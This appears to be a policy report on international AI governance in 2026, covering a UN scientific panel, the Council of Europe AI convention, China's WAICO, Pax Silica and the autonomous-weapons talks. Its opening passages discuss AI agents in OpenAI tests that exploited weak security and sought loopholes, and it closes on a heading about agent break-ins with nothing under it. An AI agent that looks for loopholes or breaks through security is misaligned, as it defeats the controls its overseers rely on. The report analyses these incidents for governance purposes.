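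Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The brief states that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it also says that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text and should not be read as a report of real motives.

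The panel partly agrees with its critics. Its press release says the immediate lesson is that someone overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the brief says the agents' behaviour follows from companies' choices about training and access. They still disagree about what better security would achieve. OpenAI can fix the problem with familiar methods if weak security was the only cause. But if training also teaches agents to look for loopholes, more capable agents will look for them in the stronger security too. That behaviour would be dangerous whether or not agents have motives.

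Tucker and colleagues would rely more on legal liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They argue that this is reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. The brief discusses liability but notes that courts would struggle to decide what caused a harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for a single company to cover. A company that expects a loss of that size to bankrupt it anyway has less reason to fear a lawsuit. Liability and international cooperation can also work together, since a government that holds its own developers liable still has no control over developers elsewhere.

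### Independence, consensus and access to data

Four days after the brief appeared, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel as opaque.

The panel has some protection against outside pressure. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help draft and edit the reports answer to the panel on content, even though they work for the United Nations University. The preliminary report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. These rules deal with direct orders better than with financial or professional ties, since a member who takes no instructions can still share the outlook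 of people who fund the field. Publishing each member's interests in detail would let readers judge this.

Consensus among 40 people from such different backgrounds could also make the findings bland. Ressa admitted that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, but saw this as a strength: "What you're receiving is the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." A government can therefore treat the report as a minimum that experts from rival countries accept. But such a minimum includes little about unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, on which experts disagree most. The preliminary report warns of these outcomes but does not estimate how likely they are.

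The panel works by consensus, but it published its first report within four months of its first meeting and its first brief less than three months later. The IPCC's major assessments take years. The AI panel can work faster partly because governments do not approve its text.

The panel's dependence on companies for data is harder to solve. It says that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. At the launch, Ressa called for independent evaluators and official statisticians to have direct access to data, with protection for users' privacy. The METR investigation shows that outsiders can sometimes examine an incident, but neither the panel nor METR has legal power to demand a company's records. Scientists could measure ozone loss and nuclear fallout without anyone's permission, but an unreleased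 AI model leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to measure.

A final complaint is that the two expert groups do the same work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI replies that other assessments are valuable but limited by geography, a focus on one sector or a lack of continuity, and that it is the only permanent UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. It also covers health, farming, education and languages, which the International AI Safety Report mostly leaves out. The two groups overlap considerably on severe risks. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report for several important claims, so governments should not count agreement between them as two independent findings.

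Some duplication may still be useful. The summit report might not continue if hosts lose interest in safety, whereas the UN panel has a formal mandate from the General Assembly. The United States objects to the UN panel's existence, so American officials may find it easier to work with the summit report, which is produced outside the UN, although they did not back its latest edition either.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

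The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue was open to companies, researchers, civil society groups and all 193 UN member states, far more countries than could take part in the AI summits or the G7. The panel's July report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, are not involved in the major discussions on governing AI.

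At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". "We can no longer say we did not know," he added, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. But participants had different priorities. Of the Dialogue's four themes, governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping countries gain the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

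Interviews before the meeting help explain the governments' choice. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said developing countries feared falling so far behind in AI that they might never catch up (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*). López pointed out that some countries still struggle with internet connections. Being left out of AI already hurts such countries, while loss of control over a frontier model is a future possibility that their governments can do little to prevent by themselves.

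These governments may accept the evidence on safety and still rank access higher, because a country with no frontier developers has nothing to restrain and more to gain by asking for access. Their interest in access could also help bring about an agreement on safety. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could offer computing power or training to countries that accept common safety rules. The Geneva meeting was a forum for discussion, with no power to make such a bargain or bind governments.

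The resolution provides for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans to publish its first comprehensive report the same year. Its members' terms run until early 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will continue after the forum created to discuss its work has ended.

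## The Council of Europe convention and the Shanghai organisation

Two treaties could impose legal duties once enough states have ratified them, unlike the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue. The first is the convention on AI that the Council of Europe, which has 46 member countries, opened for signature in September 2024. The second is the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States leads a competing group with a non-binding declaration on chips and supply chains, called Pax Silica.

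### What the convention requires

The framework convention (Council of Europe, 2024) covers the whole life of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States that join must take measures to keep AI consistent with their human rights obligations and to stop people using it to undermine courts, elections and other democratic institutions. They must also put into practice general principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

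The convention's duties are most specific where an AI system affects someone's rights. If a welfare office uses AI to decide who receives benefits, the government must make sure that the office documents how it uses the system, and that rejected applicants can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority.

States must also ensure that risks are assessed throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, require tests before its first use and after major changes. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each state decides this for itself, so a government that considered a ban and rejected it would not break the treaty.

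Most of the convention's duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says the drafters chose this wording so that a state with suitable laws would not have to pass new ones. Administrative guidance can be enough. The drafters also intended to apply existing human rights to a new technology, not to create new ones. This makes the convention easy to join for a state that already protects these rights, but limits how much difference the convention can make.

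### Private companies, national security and research

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says can include voluntary ones. One government could therefore regulate its AI developers by law while another relied on voluntary promises, and both would comply. This is a large gap because private companies build nearly all the leading models.

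Each state must declare when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take other measures, and it can change its choice at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures.

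The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly complained that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, and urged member states to apply it fully to both, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's approach to private actors to the setting of the negotiations. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States and Japan, took part in the talks, and a duty to regulate companies by law might have driven some of them away.

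States also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a 2024 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a "blanket exemption". SecurityWeek says that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as national security. It also quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who thinks the convention's principles are so broad and full of caveats that courts may struggle to enforce them.

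As written, the exemption is narrower than these criticisms suggest. It covers activities only to the extent that they relate to national security. If a police force and an intelligence agency use the same system, the convention applies to its use in ordinary police work. Exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law. But the convention gives no outside body the power to overrule a state that applies the exemption too broadly.

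The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters had little choice, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from all of the organisation's work.

For frontier AI, the exemption for research may matter more. The convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless people test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its own laboratory would mostly fall outside the convention. Governments should still exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

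### Follow-up, and why the convention is not yet in force

Once the convention is in force, its members will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes. Each state must report on what it has done within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference will have no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. Each state must set up at least one independent body at home with enough power and money to oversee compliance, and how well the convention works will depend mainly on these bodies.

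An amendment to the AI convention needs the acceptance of every party, so a single state could block any tightening of the rules. By contrast, a two-thirds majority can tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits. The AI convention does allow for further treaties on specific issues, which willing states could join without the rest. A state can leave the convention on about three months' notice.

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Eunews (2024) reported that the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Israel, signed on the day it opened for signature. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

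Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers hosted by the Council of Europe in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). EU law makes such agreements binding on its 27 member countries, but the EU's ratification counts as only one. The convention needs four more to enter into force. At least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member.

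The Dutch database listed no other ratification as of 23 October 2026. Even if four states had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. By contrast, the convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect six months after Chernobyl.

### Why governments wanted a convention

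A Council of Europe expert committee finished its paper on possible elements of an AI treaty in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. No AI disaster led to the convention. The organisation already had treaties on data protection, biomedicine and human trafficking, so a treaty on AI was a natural next step.

Concern about harm still had some influence. The explanatory report mentions discrimination, threats to democratic processes, and repression by states using AI. By 2024 these were familiar problems, unlike the catastrophes in the Bletchley declaration, and courts and regulators already knew how to deal with some of them. But the drafters also expected AI to bring challenges that nobody could yet foresee. They were acting partly as a precaution, as the ozone negotiators did, although at far lower cost.

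Governments also wanted their rules to match. Ministers asked for a treaty "conducive to innovation", and the drafters used the OECD's definition of an AI system to help countries harmonise their laws. The European Commission's reasons for joining, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), begin with the EU's AI Act and its role in "setting a standard globally". If other countries adopt similar principles, European companies are less likely to be disadvantaged by rules that only they must follow.

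The EU needed little new law to join, because it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. The convention therefore also depends on decisions about the act. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Seven other signatories, including Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership, and signing is an easy way for them to show they are moving towards European rules.

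### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. The proposal offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to developing countries' call to close the gap in access to AI.

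Countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General in attendance. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through its articles. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and its functions are to:

- match members that need AI technology or services with members that can supply them
- help members build their skills and capacity
- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards
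- encourage joint research and open-source AI
- promote global governance that fits with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations

The agreement also commits members to addressing AI's risks together, but none of these functions includes inspecting developers or limiting what they build. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later produce legally binding rules, which the UN would then find hard to ignore. This is speculative, since coordinating rules is much easier than getting governments to accept binding ones.

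A council of all the members makes the decisions, supported by a secretariat. The council works by consensus, but if consensus proves impossible, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. In an organisation of 29, this means 20 members, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision, which is less than half the membership. A boycott by ten members would stop the council from meeting.

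Magliveras puts the number of votes at 13, which is slightly too low, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. He also points out that the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so WAICO could start with three members, and two of them could hold a meeting. He warns that one vote in favour would then be enough, but that is true only if the other member abstains and the rules do not count abstentions. His broader concern is reasonable, because an organisation that small would be close to a bilateral arrangement. The agreement had not yet entered into force when he wrote in late August 2026.

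Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, uses to divide its costs. There are ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The council must approve these contributions, which must not distort the organisation's aims. This funding system lets poor countries join cheaply, but may leave WAICO dependent on China and Chinese companies if few others offer money.

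*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia sent ministers to sign, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37 (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, Fudan University, 2026).

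WAICO's attraction for many of these countries is fairly clear, since it offers the kind of help that governments had ranked above safety as a priority for the UN's Global Dialogue and does not require members to give up any technology. China gains a headquarters in Shanghai, customers for its technology and more influence over technical standards. It may also gain allies in UN debates on AI.

Any state can apply to join WAICO, whose council must approve the application. The Council of Europe's convention is harder to join for countries that did not help negotiate it, such as China. They must wait until the convention is in force and then need an invitation that every party has agreed to.

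### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, which are metals used in many electronic components. Its declaration is non-binding, so a government can join without ratifying anything. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The new signatories were the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than twelve affiliated countries took part.

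The summit also produced a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, in which the United States and 34 other countries supported what Tanner and colleagues call a "pro-growth approach" to AI. That approach is nearly the opposite of the Seoul ministers' promise to work out when a model becomes too dangerous.

In July the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. They are meant to create a system that verifies where chips, minerals and AI equipment come from and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will test it first, and other members may follow. A small country can therefore hope for faster trade and American investment, while the United States gets supply chains that depend less on China.

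Pax Silica could also have considerable power over AI development, because its principles have the support of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML respectively. Each of these companies dominates a stage of chip production. Pax Silica's supporters could in theory supply advanced chips only to countries that accept safety rules, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined it. So far, they have used the group to secure supplies and have attached no such condition.

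| | Council of Europe convention | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding after five ratifications | Binding after three ratifications | None |
| Signatories | 21 (October 2026) | 37 (end of July 2026) | 24 (June 2026) |
| Main activity | Applying human rights law to AI | Sharing AI technology and coordinating rules | Securing supplies of chips and minerals |
| Likely gain for a small member | Closer alignment with European law | Training, models and technical help | Trade, investment and access to chips |
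| Limit on the abilities of AI models | None | None | None |

### States in more than one group

Kazakhstan joined the American group at the June summit and signed the Chinese-led agreement three weeks later. A deputy prime minister who is also minister for AI signed for Kazakhstan in Shanghai, so working with both powers was presumably deliberate policy. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on its opening day and the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Kenya is a founder of WAICO and also belongs to the international network of AI institutes, in which the United States and Britain test models together.

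The United States and the EU are both in Pax Silica and have signed the Council of Europe's convention. Argentina and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica and helped negotiate the convention but have not signed it. Serbia, a member of the Council of Europe, has signed the Shanghai agreement but not the convention.

These choices fit the claim that states join AI groups more for access and political alignment than from fear of harm. A government that mainly wanted protection from dangerous AI would gain little from Pax Silica, and not much more from WAICO. The overlaps also suggest that smaller states value access more than loyalty to one side. Kazakhstan can seek chips from one group and open-source models from the other, and neither group seems to have made it choose.

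The Council of Europe's convention fits the claim less well. A state gains no chips or training by joining, and the text aims to protect people from discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions. Alignment with Europe explains some of the signatures, but it explains those of Japan and Uruguay less well, since neither is trying to join the EU. Those governments may agree with the principles. Slow ratification suggests that few signatories see the problem as urgent.

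This test is also limited because governments have been able to join groups that offer technology or state shared principles, but none that would impose strict, verified limits on frontier AI. Their choices show that access to technology is attractive, but not how many governments would accept limits if the United States and China offered to accept them too. Most of the signatories also have no frontier developers to restrain, so their decisions are weak evidence of what the two leading powers fear.

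### Is fragmentation a problem?

Having several overlapping groups can help governments experiment. A small group of willing states can start work without waiting for every government, and others can copy what succeeds. For example, governments agreed on firm cuts to HFCs by moving the problem from the climate talks to the Montreal Protocol, which had better tools for making such cuts. They could do this only because there was more than one environmental treaty.

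Participants at a private meeting of officials and experts in July 2026 saw governments' concerns about AI risks converging across different forums, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. The participants attributed this partly to the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, which describe many of the same dangers. Shared evidence may therefore keep the separate forums somewhat aligned, even when governments cannot agree on a single institution.

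The opposing view is that fragmentation lets a state join whichever group has the weakest requirements and cite its membership as proof that it is acting responsibly. Companies can likewise move risky work to countries with looser rules, and governments that want investment may compete to attract them. The problem also exists within the Council of Europe's convention, because the choice it gives members over private companies means that two members can hold their developers to very different standards. A weak agreement can also reduce the pressure on governments to negotiate a stronger one, as the partial ban on nuclear tests did.

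States have little reason yet to seek out the group with the weakest rules, because none of the three has strict rules on frontier AI. If one group adopted strict limits, its members would have a reason to leave or move work elsewhere, unless the group could offer something valuable that outsiders did not get, as the ozone treaty did with trade.

A more immediate problem is that none of the groups includes both the United States and China, so none can assure either government that its main rival will hold back too. The two powers have to seek that assurance elsewhere, including in their bilateral talks.

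The case for experiment also depends on someone comparing the results. The Council of Europe's members will have to report on their progress, but Magliveras describes no such duty for WAICO's members, and Pax Silica's signatories have no legal duties to report on. The Global Dialogue's last scheduled session, in May 2027, would be a natural place to compare the results.

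## The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's scientific panel and the Council of Europe's convention both leave out military AI. Since 2014, governments have been meeting in Geneva to discuss one type of it, autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A large majority of these governments supports new rules, and armies have begun to use such weapons, but there is still no treaty.

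### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with 128 members. Each of its five protocols deals with one kind of weapon. In 1995 the members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. No army had yet used such lasers, so the members have acted on a forecast of harm at least once. They have not agreed on a new protocol since 2003.

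Diplomats first met informally in May 2014, and in 2016 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. By 2022 there were two camps: the United States, Britain, Japan and three others proposed voluntary principles, while Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador and others called for a binding treaty, according to documents collected by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation. Fourteen delegations submitted a complete draft treaty the next year, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows.

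The group's official task changed slowly. In December 2021 the members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In November 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). Diplomats find the word "instrument" useful because it can mean either a treaty or a voluntary text.

The group's Dutch chair then revised a draft over three years. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

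### Weapons to ban and weapons to regulate

Most proposals for a treaty have two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict and weapons that target people. It would allow others, such as systems that shoot down missiles, within limits.

The September report is much stronger on the second tier. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes its main measures. Armies should:

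- keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- limit the type of target, the length and scale of the operation, and the area it covers
- be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much

The report also states that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The report does not count a weapon as autonomous if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment to strike. But the experts could not agree on what to ban. The ICRC complained that they had mostly restated general principles of law and had left out a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons.

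Agreement on two tiers would settle little without agreement on which weapons belong in each. In a 2022 working paper, China agreed that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but its definition covered only weapons that had several features at once. These included being impossible to stop after launch, and learning and changing in ways users did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict an army.

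### What the objectors argue

Russia argues that existing law is enough (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. An army that uses a weapon that cannot meet these standards is breaking the law, whether or not a person chose the target.

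Most governments reply that states did not write these laws with automated targeting in mind. The CCW's history supports them. The general rules also applied to landmines and blinding lasers, but governments still thought specific rules were necessary. Without specific rules for autonomous weapons, each army largely judges its own.

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued for a voluntary text because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could follow it without waiting for ratification. The paper also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

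Ratification can be slow. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force two years after it opened for signature. But the United States proposed taking until the end of 2029 to write a first version of the voluntary text, while seven countries that wanted a treaty proposed having a draft ready in 2027.

The claim about civilians is harder to judge, because total harm depends on both how accurate the weapons are and how often armies use them. A weapon that recognises its target more reliably than a frightened soldier could spare people nearby, and banning it would then cause deaths. But if each strike harms half as many civilians and the army carries out three times as many strikes, total harm rises by 50%. Armies rarely publish the data that would show which effect is larger.

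Military advantage is the other reason. Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Autonomy is particularly useful when the enemy jams radio signals, because a drone that has lost contact with its pilot can still finish its attack. An army that gave up autonomous weapons while its rival did not would be in the same position as the state that restrains itself alone in the two-state game.

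### The conference of November 2026

The members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but they had not begun negotiating one.

Most countries supported some kind of agreement. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained. But a country that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for "an instrument", so the vote overstates support for a treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots gives a better figure of 98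 countries in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes them as supporting a binding text or being open to negotiating one.

Members had three main plans to choose from.

| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
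| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A voluntary text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument, legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The CCW decides by consensus, so one country could stop any of these plans. Diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the EU speak (Løvold, 2026, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). On the opening day, Russia blocked the agenda, and the conference never formally adopted one.

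A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the plan's successive wordings in unusual detail, though Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, the plan for a protocol became a plan for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

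At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text proposed that states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

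The members therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding its legal status. The experts will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028. They will examine how existing law applies and whether it needs developing, and then recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Their report is due in 2028, though any one country can block it, and no treaty has to exist by then.

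The verb attracted most of the attention, but it may matter less than it seems, because Russia could have accepted "negotiate" and still vetoed the finished treaty. The members had already told the experts to "elaborate" in 2021. The object has since changed from "possible measures" to an actual instrument, which is some progress. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" was probably more serious, because it removed any promise that the text would limit anything.

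The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Where the main governments stood

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept (Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026). The United States still opposed a binding treaty, although it said that President Trump and President Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. Before the conference, Israel, Russia and the United States had all resisted a timetable for binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks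 aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that all three weakened the agreement.

According to Bot Mutiny, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. They may have been sincere, but saying so carried little risk, since both could expect Russia to block the protocol anyway. China abstained in October, which suggests caution.

Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that in October both joined 50 countries in calling for a strict mandate to negotiate. The later Bot Mutiny report lists them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

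### The landmine treaty

Thirty years ago, another majority failed to get a ban on anti-personnel landmines from the same forum. These mines explode when a person steps on or near them, and they can kill for decades after a war. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Red Cross surgeons in places such as Afghanistan and Cambodia recorded the injuries. A buried mine usually tears off a foot or part of a leg and drives earth and metal into what remains, so surgeons could identify the cause from the wound. Many of the patients were farmers or children. In 1992, six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which brought such evidence to governments and the public.

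The CCW's members responded in May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning mines. Austria wrote the first drafts. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and for a delay of several years. When the other countries refused, it left without agreeing to the treaty.

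Leaving the consensus forum meant that countries that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines no longer had to weaken it for those that did not. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear the minefields. The treaty came into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

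The treaty had a large effect on its members, considering that it has no inspectors. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about thirty of them have finished clearing their land. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's annual survey, recorded over 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Some of this decline came from wars ending and from clearance that donors might have paid for anyway.

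Countries outside the treaty also changed their behavior, but less reliably. Legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, partly because most potential buyers had joined the treaty. The United States has barely used the mines since 1991, but it never gave up the right to use them, and in 2024 it sent some to Ukraine. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Recorded casualties rose again to more than 6,000 in 2024.

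The war also weakened the treaty among its members. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave. They had become more afraid of an invasion, but had learned nothing new about what mines do to civilians.

### Could willing states do the same for autonomous weapons?

Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. They could hold their own conference, as in 1997, or use the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that countries can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The 98 countries that Stop Killer Robots counted would be a good start, even if some dropped out.

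The comparison with mines is close because a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Once a soldier has buried it, nobody decides whom it will kill. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people for a similar reason.

But evidence of harm from autonomous weapons would be much harder to gather. A wound from a drone looks the same whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator. The report did not establish that such a drone had killed anyone while choosing its own target. An investigator would need the weapon's software records to prove that, and the army that used the weapon controls those records.

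Campaigners also risk relying on evidence about technology other than autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian pointed to tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran for which Israel and the United States used AI-enabled targeting systems. If an officer chose each target and the moment of attack, the weapons would not count as autonomous under the September report, however little time the officer spent deciding. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover those strikes.

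There are still few clear cases of autonomous attacks. Activists say armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, but not on a wide scale (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The evidence dilemma applies here too, because a ban would be easiest to agree on before armies depend on these weapons, but dozens of armies may have them by the time investigators can document many deaths.

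Autonomous weapons are also more useful to armies than landmines were. A 1996 ICRC study, endorsed by serving and retired officers, found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war. It would be hard to argue the same about drones today. Cheating on a ban would also be easier, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, whereas treaty members can count and destroy mines.

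日本時事新聞 argues that Japan has good reason to stay in the consensus forum. A treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. But those same countries can block binding rules in the consensus forum indefinitely, so Japan would be giving up a treaty that some countries would obey while it waits for one that may never exist.

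A treaty among willing states could still discourage most countries from buying autonomous weapons that target people, shrink the market for them and give members' armies a reason to insist on human control. Those effects would matter most in countries that do not expect to fight a major power. Ukraine, Poland and South Korea would have to weigh the treaty against their fear of facing an enemy that had not signed it.

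## Incidents with AI agents, the Security Council and the US–China alert channel

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons can cite few confirmed attacks. By September 2026, governments had two documented incidents involving civilian AI agents, both with systems that OpenAI was testing. That month the UN Security Council discussed the safety of frontier AI, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two countries had already agreed in May, before either incident, to talk about AI, so the incidents may not have brought about the September agreement.

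### Two break-ins

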